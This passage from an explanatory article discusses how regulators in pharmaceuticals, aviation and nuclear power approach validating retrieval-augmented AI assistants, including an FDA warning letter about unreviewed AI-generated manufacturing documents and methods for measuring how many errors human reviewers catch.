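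In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch notes that drug makers already use statistics to validate processes with natural variation, such as visual inspection of products. He argues that similar principles can apply to RAG systems, provided the manufacturer controls the whole path from document selection to the answer. The comparison helps in choosing sample sizes but is less useful for choosing questions, because an inspector looks for a known set of defects, while operators can ask almost anything.

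In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Under this approach, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation uses unverified output in work that affects safety, it should have the tool qualified, with stricter qualification for higher risks. EASA also suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

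EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as a first step, to be followed by a second proposal applying the framework to the rules of each aviation domain. For now, an authority that buys a drone assistant has principles to follow, but neither EASA's paper nor the draft annex on medicines sets a numerical pass mark.

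Nuclear guidance is even less specific. The British, American and Canadian regulators have published joint principles for developers, licensees and regulators, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists summarising plant data and writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI. Adelard warns that testing is limited because nobody has fully specified how the system should behave and its decision-making is opaque. It recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including the people who use it, before those of the model.

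Companies are already using such tools. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* describes Gordian, a RAG tool that drafts US nuclear licensing documents. Experts wrote instructions for each step that limit the model to statements it can cite and require it to check its own output. These controls resemble the Swiss assistant's prompts, and the Swiss results show that a model can still produce unsupported sentences despite such instructions.

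### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

All of these bodies rely to some extent on people checking the output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a case of inadequate checking in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that followed an inspection in October 2025. The owner had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records, and the FDA treated the firm's failure to review these documents adequately as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c).

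The firm had also distributed its products without first doing the process validation that 21 CFR 211.100 requires. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear every output. AI was only part of the problem, since the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without microbiological tests.

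The letter shows a kind of omission that a test of specific questions would miss. An assistant might answer questions about process validation correctly but leave it out when a new manufacturer asks what to do before selling a product. An acceptance test should therefore include some broad questions, graded against an expert's list of duties. The letter doesn't describe how the AI agents worked, so it isn't evidence about RAG in particular.

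There is little evidence on how many errors reviewers catch. In the TREC study described earlier, human assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its labels first, so people who review an assistant's answers may also tend to agree with them. The physician in the cardiology study found small numerical errors that the judge had accepted, but nobody measured how many errors the physician missed.

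Regulators are cautious about relying on human oversight. EASA warns that people may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. EMA asked its experts whether human oversight is sufficient to ensure accuracy. Under the PIC/S draft, an organisation that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's performance, as it would for any other manual process.

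A reviewer's method matters as much as their skill. A reviewer who reads only the passages the assistant cites can catch an invented duty to ask the tower's owner for permission, but would approve an answer based on the 2018 rule on bystanders, because the cited text supports it. To verify answers independently in EASA's sense, the reviewer must look up the current regulation without relying on the assistant's search, and this takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

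An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors among ordinary answers and recording how many they catch. The errors should include wrong numbers, omitted conditions, and superseded rules with genuine citations. They should be rare, because reviewers may read less carefully after approving a hundred correct answers than when they expect a mistake on every page. If reviewers catch 60 out of 60 varied errors, the result supports a miss rate below 5%.

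The two tests together give the rate at which dangerous answers reach operators. If 1% of the assistant's answers permit a prohibited flight and reviewers catch 80% of those, 0.2% of all answers, or 20 in 10,000, are dangerous and still reach an operator. The 80% has to be measured on errors like the assistant's own, because reviewers who catch nearly every wrong number but few missing conditions would do much worse with an assistant that mostly leaves conditions out.
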